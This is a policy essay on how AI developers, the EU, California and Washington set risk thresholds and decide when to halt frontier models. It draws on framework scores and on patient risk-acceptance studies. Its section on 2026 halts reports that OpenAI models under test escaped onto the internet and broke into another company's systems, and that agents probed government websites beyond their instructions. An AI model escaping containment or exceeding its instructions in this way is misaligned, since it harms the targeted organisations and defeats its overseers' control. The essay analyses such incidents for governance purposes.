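OpenAI defines most of its thresholds in words, but the one for AI that speeds up AI research includes numbers. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI could only confirm this months after the acceleration began, which is late for a threshold meant to stop development.

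Anthropic ties its capability thresholds to sets of required safeguards. Under the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model may go ahead, and they share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board approves the policy. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's conduct can go to board members.

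That version also committed Anthropic to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version that dropped its promises to pause unilaterally, so outsiders could no longer hold the company to them. Anthropic still delayed training nine months later.

Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and an alert level below each gives early warning. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the threshold within months. It sped up its work on safeguards in response. Google's framework does not specify who makes such decisions beyond "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had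 crossed it and what to do about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also reserved the option to relax their safeguards if a competitor behaved worse. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would add little risk if another developer had already released a dangerous model without equivalent protections, so it might then lower its requirements. This is sensible for one company considering one release, but if every company follows the same rule, the least careful one determines how far the rest can relax their safeguards.

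### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI's researchers graded the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, most of them drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two groups of criteria, one on setting a risk tolerance (the most risk a company will accept) and one on governance. It also shows the scores for the single criterion on whether a company consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators about that tolerance.

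| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Governance | Consulting the public or regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 49% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 35% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 38% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 21% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 16% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 23% | 0% |
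| Magic | 11% | 9% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 18% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 7% | 0% |

Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning "relevant high-quality research" and information shared in industry forums. Neither involves consulting the public or a regulator, so in practice all twelve score close to zero.

The grading scheme also gives consultation very little weight. The criterion makes up half of a subgroup that counts for 20% of the tolerance score. The tolerance score counts for 35% of its section, and the section for a quarter of the total. A company that held an exemplary public consultation on acceptable risk would therefore gain only about 0.9 percentage points overall (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.35 × 0.25).

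The companies have explained who decides whether to stop much better than what would make them stop. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether development or release may proceed. Yet none expressed its risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, or described how it had arrived at one. The companies that quantified harm used widely different numbers. xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured.

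Promises to halt were also weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50%. Meta would stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed catastrophes, so it might not stop for a second model with the same ability. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

These grades are for written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Still, the low scores for tolerance do not depend on fine judgements, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

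Companies can also change their commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Some revisions reflect learning, as SaferAI's researchers acknowledge, but when a company gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

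### The halts of 2026

OpenAI's August pause came a few weeks after it disclosed that models under test had escaped onto the internet and broken into another company's systems. *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company first paused some testing of Astra, an unreleased model, because internal assessments had shown "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity". On 18 August it paused some training too, saying it needed time to bring its monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security up to its own standards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that it moved resources towards safety. Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

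OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing how its agents had behaved on government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the incidents to the summer, so OpenAI was reacting quickly to the disclosure rather than to the incidents. Transluce, an outside evaluator, separately reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to carry out a hack. OpenAI did not confirm this.

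In November, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training to allow time to secure its model weights and improve alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a slower schedule could have worried new investors.

| Halt | Trigger | Who decided | How the public learned | Who decides on resumption |
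|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | An escape during testing and growing capabilities | OpenAI | Company blog post | OpenAI, once it meets its own standards |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Agents exceeding their instructions | OpenAI | Company statement | OpenAI, when "confident" in added safeguards |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model fell short of the company's bar | OpenAI | Company's own account to the press | OpenAI |
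| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | Precaution, with no incident | Anthropic | Essay by the chief executive | Anthropic, after at least six weeks |

The pause in testing Astra comes closest to how the frameworks are supposed to work, because staff measured a capability and the company stopped. In the other cases, the company reacted to an incident, applied a general standard or took a precaution. None of the four companies' decisions in the table rested on a published probability of harm.

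This record supports relying on company experts more than sceptics might expect. OpenAI twice stopped training despite strong commercial reasons to continue, and Anthropic gave up six weeks of a lead it measures in months. A regulator would have struggled to act as early as Anthropic did, because it would have had no incident to cite.

But we only see the halts that companies chose to make and announce. Outsiders rarely hear about cases in which a company should have halted a system and did not. One such case may have surfaced in September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI recognised the danger but those with the power to halt did not act on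 it, so letting a company decide is not the same as letting its experts decide.

The conditions for resuming are also hard to check. "Confident" describes a state of mind, and nobody outside the company can test whether OpenAI's leaders have reached it. Amodei's assurance also depends on belief. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

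### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal power to halt a model, but companies still set the limits. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, usually as levels of capability, and explains its choices. It then assesses its model against those criteria. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has committed to fix the problem or, where necessary, to withhold or withdraw the model. The code is voluntary, though signing is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act.

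The code also asks companies to say whether and how input from outsiders, including governments, affects the decision to proceed. As with the Seoul commitments, a company may answer that outside input has no effect.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can intervene through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before either step, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever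 is higher.

The burden of proof therefore shifts from the company to the Commission when a model is released. Before release, a company that has signed the code must satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable, but afterwards the Commission needs evidence of danger to force the model off the market. If experts disagree about whether a model poses a serious risk and its developer has judged the risk acceptable, the model will probably stay in use.

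The Scientific Panel, one of two advisory bodies, is made up of experts whom the Commission selects for their knowledge and who must be independent of AI providers. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the Commission can then open an evaluation. The panel can start a process that can lead to a halt, but it cannot order one or set the risk threshold.

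The Commission appoints the Advisory Forum's members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, so the forum represents interests as well as expertise. It prepares opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the board of member states asks for them. It cannot issue an alert about a model, so civil society is less able to prompt a halt than the scientists are.

All of these powers depend on the AI Office finding out that something has gone wrong. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal think tank LawAI, cites an incident in May 2026 that OpenAI did not report. It also cites a June incident involving an Australian government health portal; OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about that one. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty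 about which incidents the duty covers. A company that reads the definition narrowly can leave the regulator uninformed and still comply with the law as it interprets it.

### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain the thresholds they use to identify models capable of catastrophe. Developers that make a material change to their framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days, which should make it harder to weaken a framework unnoticed. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

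Fines run up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026, 30,000 times as much. Since the state holds a company to its own framework, a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less. SaferAI's researchers add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and phrases such as "as appropriate" leave it unclear.

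SB 53 gives no official the power to stop training or to order a model out of use because its risk is too high. California's November 2026 recommendations would have the state set standards and give it the power to shut systems down in an emergency. A public authority, rather than the company, would then set the limit and order the halt, but the company would still estimate the risk unless the state ran its own tests.

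### Washington

Federal arrangements have so far focused on testing. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By August, the White House had a framework for vetting models before release but would share the details only with a select group of companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the standard a model has to meet. If the standard is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it is strict or whether officials applied it.

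Testing also does not amount to a power to halt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the government. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up with every release.

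President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the "morally binding" White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everything and makes sure problems are fixed.

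This would be an improvement for many firms. SaferAI found no internal audit in seven of the twelve frameworks, and a board committee overseeing risk at only three companies. However, the accord's auditors check whether a company's controls work, not whether its threshold is strict enough, so a company could pass every audit with a very lax threshold. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the same firms would also set any common threshold.

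The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump said the companies should police themselves, although the accord's text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

### Anthropic's proposals and the charge of capture

Anthropic has asked for legal requirements that go beyond the accord. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company published a legislative framework at the same time. Its main duties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months,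 report serious security incidents to a federal agency within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The government could block risky models.

The framework would also rate evaluators and assign them to companies to counter "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the most lenient auditor. This addresses a weakness of early AI audits, in which developers chose and paid their own assessors. Mascellino's description of the accord includes no equivalent measure.

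Amodei's November outline has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace frontier development. Anthropic says it has begun to follow them voluntarily. It has embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and it will experiment with waiting 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it in research to improve its successors. The wait gives evaluators some time to find problems, but Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

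The political scientist Dave Karpf criticized Amodei's earlier proposals, from September, as self-interested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and that an evaluator invited in by a company has no such penalties behind it. The November outline partly answers this objection because it proposes legislation.

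Sacks, by contrast, in October criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks argued that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later called the November outline "regulatory capture". On this view, a rich company is asking for rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

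Sacks has a point about the compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will catch smaller firms. That is a reason to change who the rules cover, and SB 53 offers one way to do so, imposing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is a weaker argument against the rest of the plan, which would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals and let officials block Anthropic's models. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, as Lotz reported. A company trying to escape strict regulation would more likely want a single federal limit that no state could tighten. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does accept that federal law should override state law on the specific safety functions it covers, but according to The Decoder, only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

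Karpf feared the rules would be too weak to restrain Anthropic, while Sacks feared they would burden everyone else. Both worries arise because Anthropic drafted the proposals, and its good faith cannot resolve either one. A legislature with its own technical staff could use the draft and still choose the thresholds itself. Older industries have a much longer history of regulators relying on the firms they supervise.

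### Where affected people come in

None of these arrangements gives the people at risk a vote on the limit or on a halt.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the limit | Who can order a halt | Role for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company | The company's leaders, sometimes its board | No formal role |
| EU AI Act and code | The company | The company or the Commission | Civil society seats on an advisory body |
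| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | Anyone can report an incident |
| White House Accord | The companies | The company | None |
| Amodei's November outline | Left to legislation | The company or the government | None among its five principles |

Europe comes closest to giving affected communities a role. Civil society has places on the Advisory Forum, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the code of practice, which 13 independent experts drafted. But AI companies also took part in the drafting, and they can assign more staff to it than a patients' group can. The code left companies to define acceptable risk, so even wide participation gave the participants no say over the threshold. The AI Act also does not require civil society members to answer to the people a model could harm, and they are closer to expert advocates than to an affected community's own representatives.

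California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Someone whose clinic has lost its records in an AI-driven attack can tell the state directly. These reports are useful for estimating risk, particularly when companies under-report, but they come after the harm and give the person no influence over what the state or the company does next.

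Anthropic consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to its safety policy and sends it the reports behind deployment decisions. The trust is better understood as another expert check than as public representation inside the company, because the public does not choose the trustees and cannot remove them.

The American proposals would probably add a comment period at most. If Congress told an agency to write safety standards, federal law would normally require the agency to publish a draft and consider comments before making it final. People could argue that a limit of 1 in 10,000 was too lax, and the agency would have to address significant objections. They cannot challenge the White House's vetting framework in this way because they do not know what is in it.

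## Surveys of who should decide and how much risk is acceptable

Public comments and advisory seats reveal little about what people outside the companies want. In several surveys, researchers have asked experts or the public directly who should control the risks of AI. It is harder to ask how much risk people would accept, and the best evidence on that comes from patients choosing medical treatments.

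### What experts want

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from September and October 2024 in which experts rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, though not all answered every question.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
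| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting outer bounds | -0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Company control, which is roughly how things work today, scored lower than any of the other 97 statements. The only option with clear support was panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others, which is easy to agree with because it leaves nobody out. The statement did not specify how many votes each group would have, or what would happen if the companies wanted a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the affected people wanted 1 in a million.

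Experts also wanted many groups to contribute to the decision. Research institutions scored 1.43 as a source of input, civil society 1.28, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04 and the general public 0.66. Some respondents warned that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Such knowledge matters less for choosing the limit than for estimating the risk.

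The experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey). Only the statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold scored higher (1.56). The experts also agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44).

The experts surveyed were lukewarm about every method of choosing a risk threshold. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits borrowed from other industries 0.61, cost-benefit analysis 0.59 and people's preferences -0.02. The survey statement about preferences referred to those inferred from behaviour, as in Starr's method, so its score does not show that experts reject asking people what they would accept.

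Support for halting depended on how the statement was worded. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether a company pauses development scored 0.50 and had the second-widest disagreement in the survey. Support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 when it specified that a model had crossed a red line. Respondents were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether risk thresholds should be kept out of strict rules, such as a ban on releasing any system above the limit, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They agreed much more strongly (1.49) that a company should examine such a system further before releasing it. Many of these experts seem to want a risk threshold that leads to further examination rather than a halt.

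### Companies and everyone else

Private-sector respondents were less supportive of rules that would expose companies to outside judgement. They gave a score of 0.50 to the idea that a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, while other respondents gave it 1.33. They were neutral (-0.08) on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which others supported (0.70). They were also less concerned about the limitations of current model tests (0.67 against 1.45).

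These gaps are consistent with the worry about conflicts of interest, but they come from very few respondents. The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues reported are all exact multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that only about a dozen people in that group responded. The private sector also includes consultants and firms that only use AI, so the gaps may not reflect the views of frontier developers.

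The whole sample has limits too. Of the people invited, 268 belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 were other AI researchers. More than half of those invited did not take part. Among respondents who gave their location, 61% lived in the United States, Britain or France. The survey is decent evidence that people who advise governments on AI distrust company-set thresholds, but it cannot show how common that view is among all experts or what the people at risk think. As Schuett and colleagues acknowledged, asking 98 questions about thresholds may also have implied that thresholds are desirable.

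OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* was meant to fill some of these gaps. It invited comments from anyone, and 45 people or organisations replied to six open questions. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, and Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the OECD expert group behind the consultation. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment when discussing how to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. But people who answer technical questions on an OECD website are unlikely to be typical of the public, so these numbers are almost no evidence of wider opinion.

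### What the public wants

Polls with broader samples also show distrust of companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an October poll in which Americans picked the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry were the choice of 48%, while 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the listed bodies.

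This is evidence that Americans see independent experts as more legitimate than regulators. But "regulate" covers all five parts of a threshold decision, and someone may trust scientists to test a model without wanting them to decide how many deaths are acceptable. None of the four answers involved affected people or a citizens' assembly, so we can't tell from the poll whether Americans would prefer them to experts.

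In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent compared pairs of hypothetical policies and chose between them. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

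Safety had the largest effect on respondents' choices. They chose proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They chose government control only about three points more often than control by firms. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured governments, Brazilians slightly favoured firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but people in China preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, and an international threshold would need both countries' cooperation.

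Lundgren and Tallberg also compared ordinary respondents with an elite group of highly educated, high-income people in managerial or professional jobs. The elite respondents cared less about putting safety first and more about having governments in charge. Regulators and expert panels recruit mostly from this group, so they might choose a looser limit than the public would, even without pressure from industry. The experiment does not test this directly, because it concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare and set no numerical limits.

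*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% chose "too fast" to describe the pace of AI development. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University's national poll of adults, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

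The same poll offered four options for the pace of development. It found that 47% wanted to slow down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The second group would in effect put the burden of proof on developers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

These answers are too vague to set a threshold. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" could want a limit of 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. The questions also included little about what people would give up, such as an earlier cure for a relative's cancer.

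### How likely, and how likely is too likely

Some surveys ask people how probable a catastrophe is, but not what probability they would accept. A respondent may put the risk at 5% and think even 0.001% is too high.

Estimates of the risk also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 people who answered a similar question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most. But part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, because the audience picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question specified that AI development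 would be "unimpeded".

Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked more than 270 experts about disasters such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such a disaster between 2025 and 2030 if nothing changed. Spread evenly over five years, 10% is about 2% a year, or some 200 times the British upper limit for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The comparison is loose, because the British limit covers a single activity and the experts were judging all AI, including purely financial losses. But if their estimates are even roughly right, the risk is far above a limit of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, so the choice between those limits hardly matters.

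### Turning answers into a limit

Health economists have developed ways to find a person's maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of a stated harm that they would accept for a stated benefit. The simplest is the threshold technique. An interviewer offers a patient a drug that would, for example, halve the chance of needing a wheelchair, but carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. If the patient accepts, the interviewer raises the risk to 1 in 100, and if the patient refuses that, lowers it to 1 in 300. A patient who accepts 1 in 300 has a maximum acceptable risk somewhere between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. The method is quick and gives a separate range for each person, but the first number can influence the answers, because 1 in 100 may seem safe to a patient who was first offered 1 in 10.

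In a discrete choice experiment, such as Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people instead choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, without having to name a number. Analysts use the pattern of choices to work out each feature's utility, a score for how attractive the feature makes an option.

Suppose researchers ask people about an AI model that would bring new medicines to patients five years sooner but add some yearly risk of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. In this invented example, the researchers calculate from people's choices that the earlier medicines raise utility by 1.2 units and that each additional 1-in-10,000 of yearly risk lowers it by 0.3. The maximum acceptable risk is the point where the loss in utility equals the gain. Since 1.2 ÷ 0.3 = 4, that is 4 in 10,000 per year, or 1 in 2,500.

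The usual statistical model also predicts that the share of people who would choose to release the AI model rather than do without it is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−V)), where V is the net utility.

| Yearly risk | Net utility of release | Share choosing release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 in 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 6 in 10,000 | −0.6 | 35% |

The limit depends on the voting rule here too. Half the people would refuse a release at the "maximum acceptable risk", and if a release needed 70% support, the limit would fall to about 1.2 in 10,000.

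The result also depends heavily on whether people take in the probabilities. Suppose respondents found the numbers confusing and reacted to them only a third as strongly. The estimated weight on each additional 1-in-10,000 risk would fall to 0.1, and the calculated limit would triple to 12 in 10,000, even though nobody had become more willing to take risks. This is a serious problem for AI, because the probability neglect that Sunstein described would make the public look more tolerant of catastrophe than it is.

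### A survey that helped approve a device

The FDA has already used a discrete choice experiment in a real decision. Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Incorporating Patient-Preference Evidence into Regulatory Decision Making*, asked 540 American adults with obesity to choose between hypothetical devices that differed in weight loss, danger and other features. They used the answers to build a tool that calculates the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years.

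In January 2015, the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks nerve signals between the brain and the stomach, even though it had missed the main target of its trial. Patients who received the treatment lost 8.5 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, short of the target of 10. But an advisory committee thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and the FDA also considered a survey showing that some patients would accept such risks for the expected weight loss.

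This is a good example of dividing a decision. Patients supplied the values, the trial measured the effects, experts gave advice and the regulator decided. The FDA also sponsored the survey, whereas a manufacturer would have had an incentive to design questions that made patients seem more willing to accept risk.

However, the FDA could rely on the more risk-tolerant patients because everyone else could refuse the implant. People can't opt out of a pandemic that someone created with an AI model, so a limit for that risk would also have to protect those who are more cautious than average.

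### Patients and their neurologists

Studies of the drug natalizumab compare experts with affected people more directly. Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. It can lead to a rare brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). Its makers once withdrew it from the market because of this infection, but it later returned. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* (Tur, Tintoré and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 20% of patients with PML die and 40% of the survivors are left with serious disabilities.

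Heesen, Kleiter and colleagues (2010), in *Risk perception in natalizumab-treated multiple sclerosis patients and their neurologists*, gave 69 German patients and 66 neurologists the same three-page leaflet about PML. They then asked the patients at what risk they would stop taking the drug, and the neurologists at what risk they would stop a patient's treatment. The choices were 1 in 100,000, 2 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10.

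| Risk at which they would stop | Patients | Neurologists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10,000 or lower | 17% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 54% | 48% |
| Higher than 1 in 100 | 29% | 3% |

In the study, 76% of patients correctly answered a general test question on risk, against 92% of neurologists. But patients who answered correctly accepted about as much risk as those who did not, so the study provides no evidence that better numerical skills would have closed the gap in accepted risk between the two groups.

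Patients rated the severity of the disease at 8.5 out of 10 on average, while neurologists rated it at 6.5, but these ratings did not predict how much risk a person would accept. Both groups also thought the drug kept 50% of patients from getting worse over two years, but the figure in the main trial was 12%. A well-informed group might therefore accept less risk than either group did.

The four choices were also too far apart. When the study appeared, the risk for patients treated for at least two years was about 1 in 1,000, which falls between two of the choices, 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. At that risk, between 17% and 71% of the patients might have stopped treatment, and between 49% and 97% of the neurologists. The study clearly shows that patients accepted more risk than neurologists, but not whether most patients would have accepted the actual risk.

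A larger study supports the main result. Heesen, Kleiter and colleagues (2017), in *Benefit-risk perception of natalizumab therapy*, surveyed 801 patients taking natalizumab and 99 neurologists. The patients thought their risk of PML was higher than the neurologists did, yet they were still willing to accept a higher risk. This time, the two groups saw the disease as about equally threatening. Both again overestimated the benefits of treatment.

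People on natalizumab may be unusually willing to accept risk, though. Tur and colleagues compared 114 of them with 22 patients on milder drugs. They asked each patient to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to continue a treatment with a given yearly risk of a serious side effect. At a risk of 1 in 5,000, patients on natalizumab averaged 7.5 and the others 4.8. At 1 in 100, the averages were 4.3 and 2.4. Patients more comfortable with risk may have chosen the riskier drug, or taking it may have made them used to the danger. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations. If people do get used to a risk, regular AI users might favor a looser limit when surveyed than they would have before they started using AI.

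Experts and affected people can read the same evidence, understand it reasonably well and still choose very different limits. This is a strong reason not to treat an expert's limit as a substitute for the one affected people would choose. It does not follow that affected people generally accept more risk than experts. The neurologists had no disease of their own to treat and may have feared causing harm, whereas an AI company's experts stand to gain from a release.

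### From patients to bystanders

Most of these patients were at least answering about a drug they were taking. Of the 69 patients in the 2010 study, 64 filled in the questionnaire while waiting for their next infusion. Questions about AI catastrophes would be much more hypothetical, because people have no experience of such an event and face no consequences for a careless answer.

Small probabilities would also make survey answers hard to interpret. Tur and colleagues tried to help respondents by comparing each risk with an unrelated event of similar likelihood. Even so, raising the yearly risk from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 5,000 lowered the natalizumab patients' average score by 1.4 points, slightly more than raising it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 did, although the second increase adds 50 times as much risk. An analyst who assumed that each unit of risk matters equally would therefore calculate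 a much stricter limit from the first increase than from the second. Many proposed limits for AI involve probabilities well below 1 in 5,000, where this problem is likely to be worst.

The biggest difference is that a patient both bears the risk and receives the benefit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the same survey, adds that the most vulnerable are not those most responsible for addressing the risks. Many vulnerable people may also gain little from a particular model.

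In the invented example of a model that speeds up medicines, a fifth of people, the users, might value the benefit at 1.2, as before, while the rest, the bystanders, expect to gain little and value it at 0.15. If everyone dislikes the risk equally, users would accept a risk of 4 in 10,000 and bystanders only 0.5 in 10,000, so a survey of users alone would allow eight times as much risk as a survey of bystanders. Averaging the utilities of the whole population gives a limit of 1.2 in 10,000, more than twice what bystanders would accept, because the users' gains outweigh the bystanders' objections. Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk would rule this out unless the bystanders also benefited.

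Asking people about their own risk would not solve the problem either. The 0.1 expected deaths a year in the first worked example, spread evenly over 8 billion people, would give each person a risk of 1 in 80 billion a year, which almost anyone would ignore. But if everyone accepted a personal risk of 1 in a million a year, that limit would permit an average of 8,000 deaths a year. Researchers would have to ask people what chance of a disaster they would accept for society as a whole, and tell them who would benefit.

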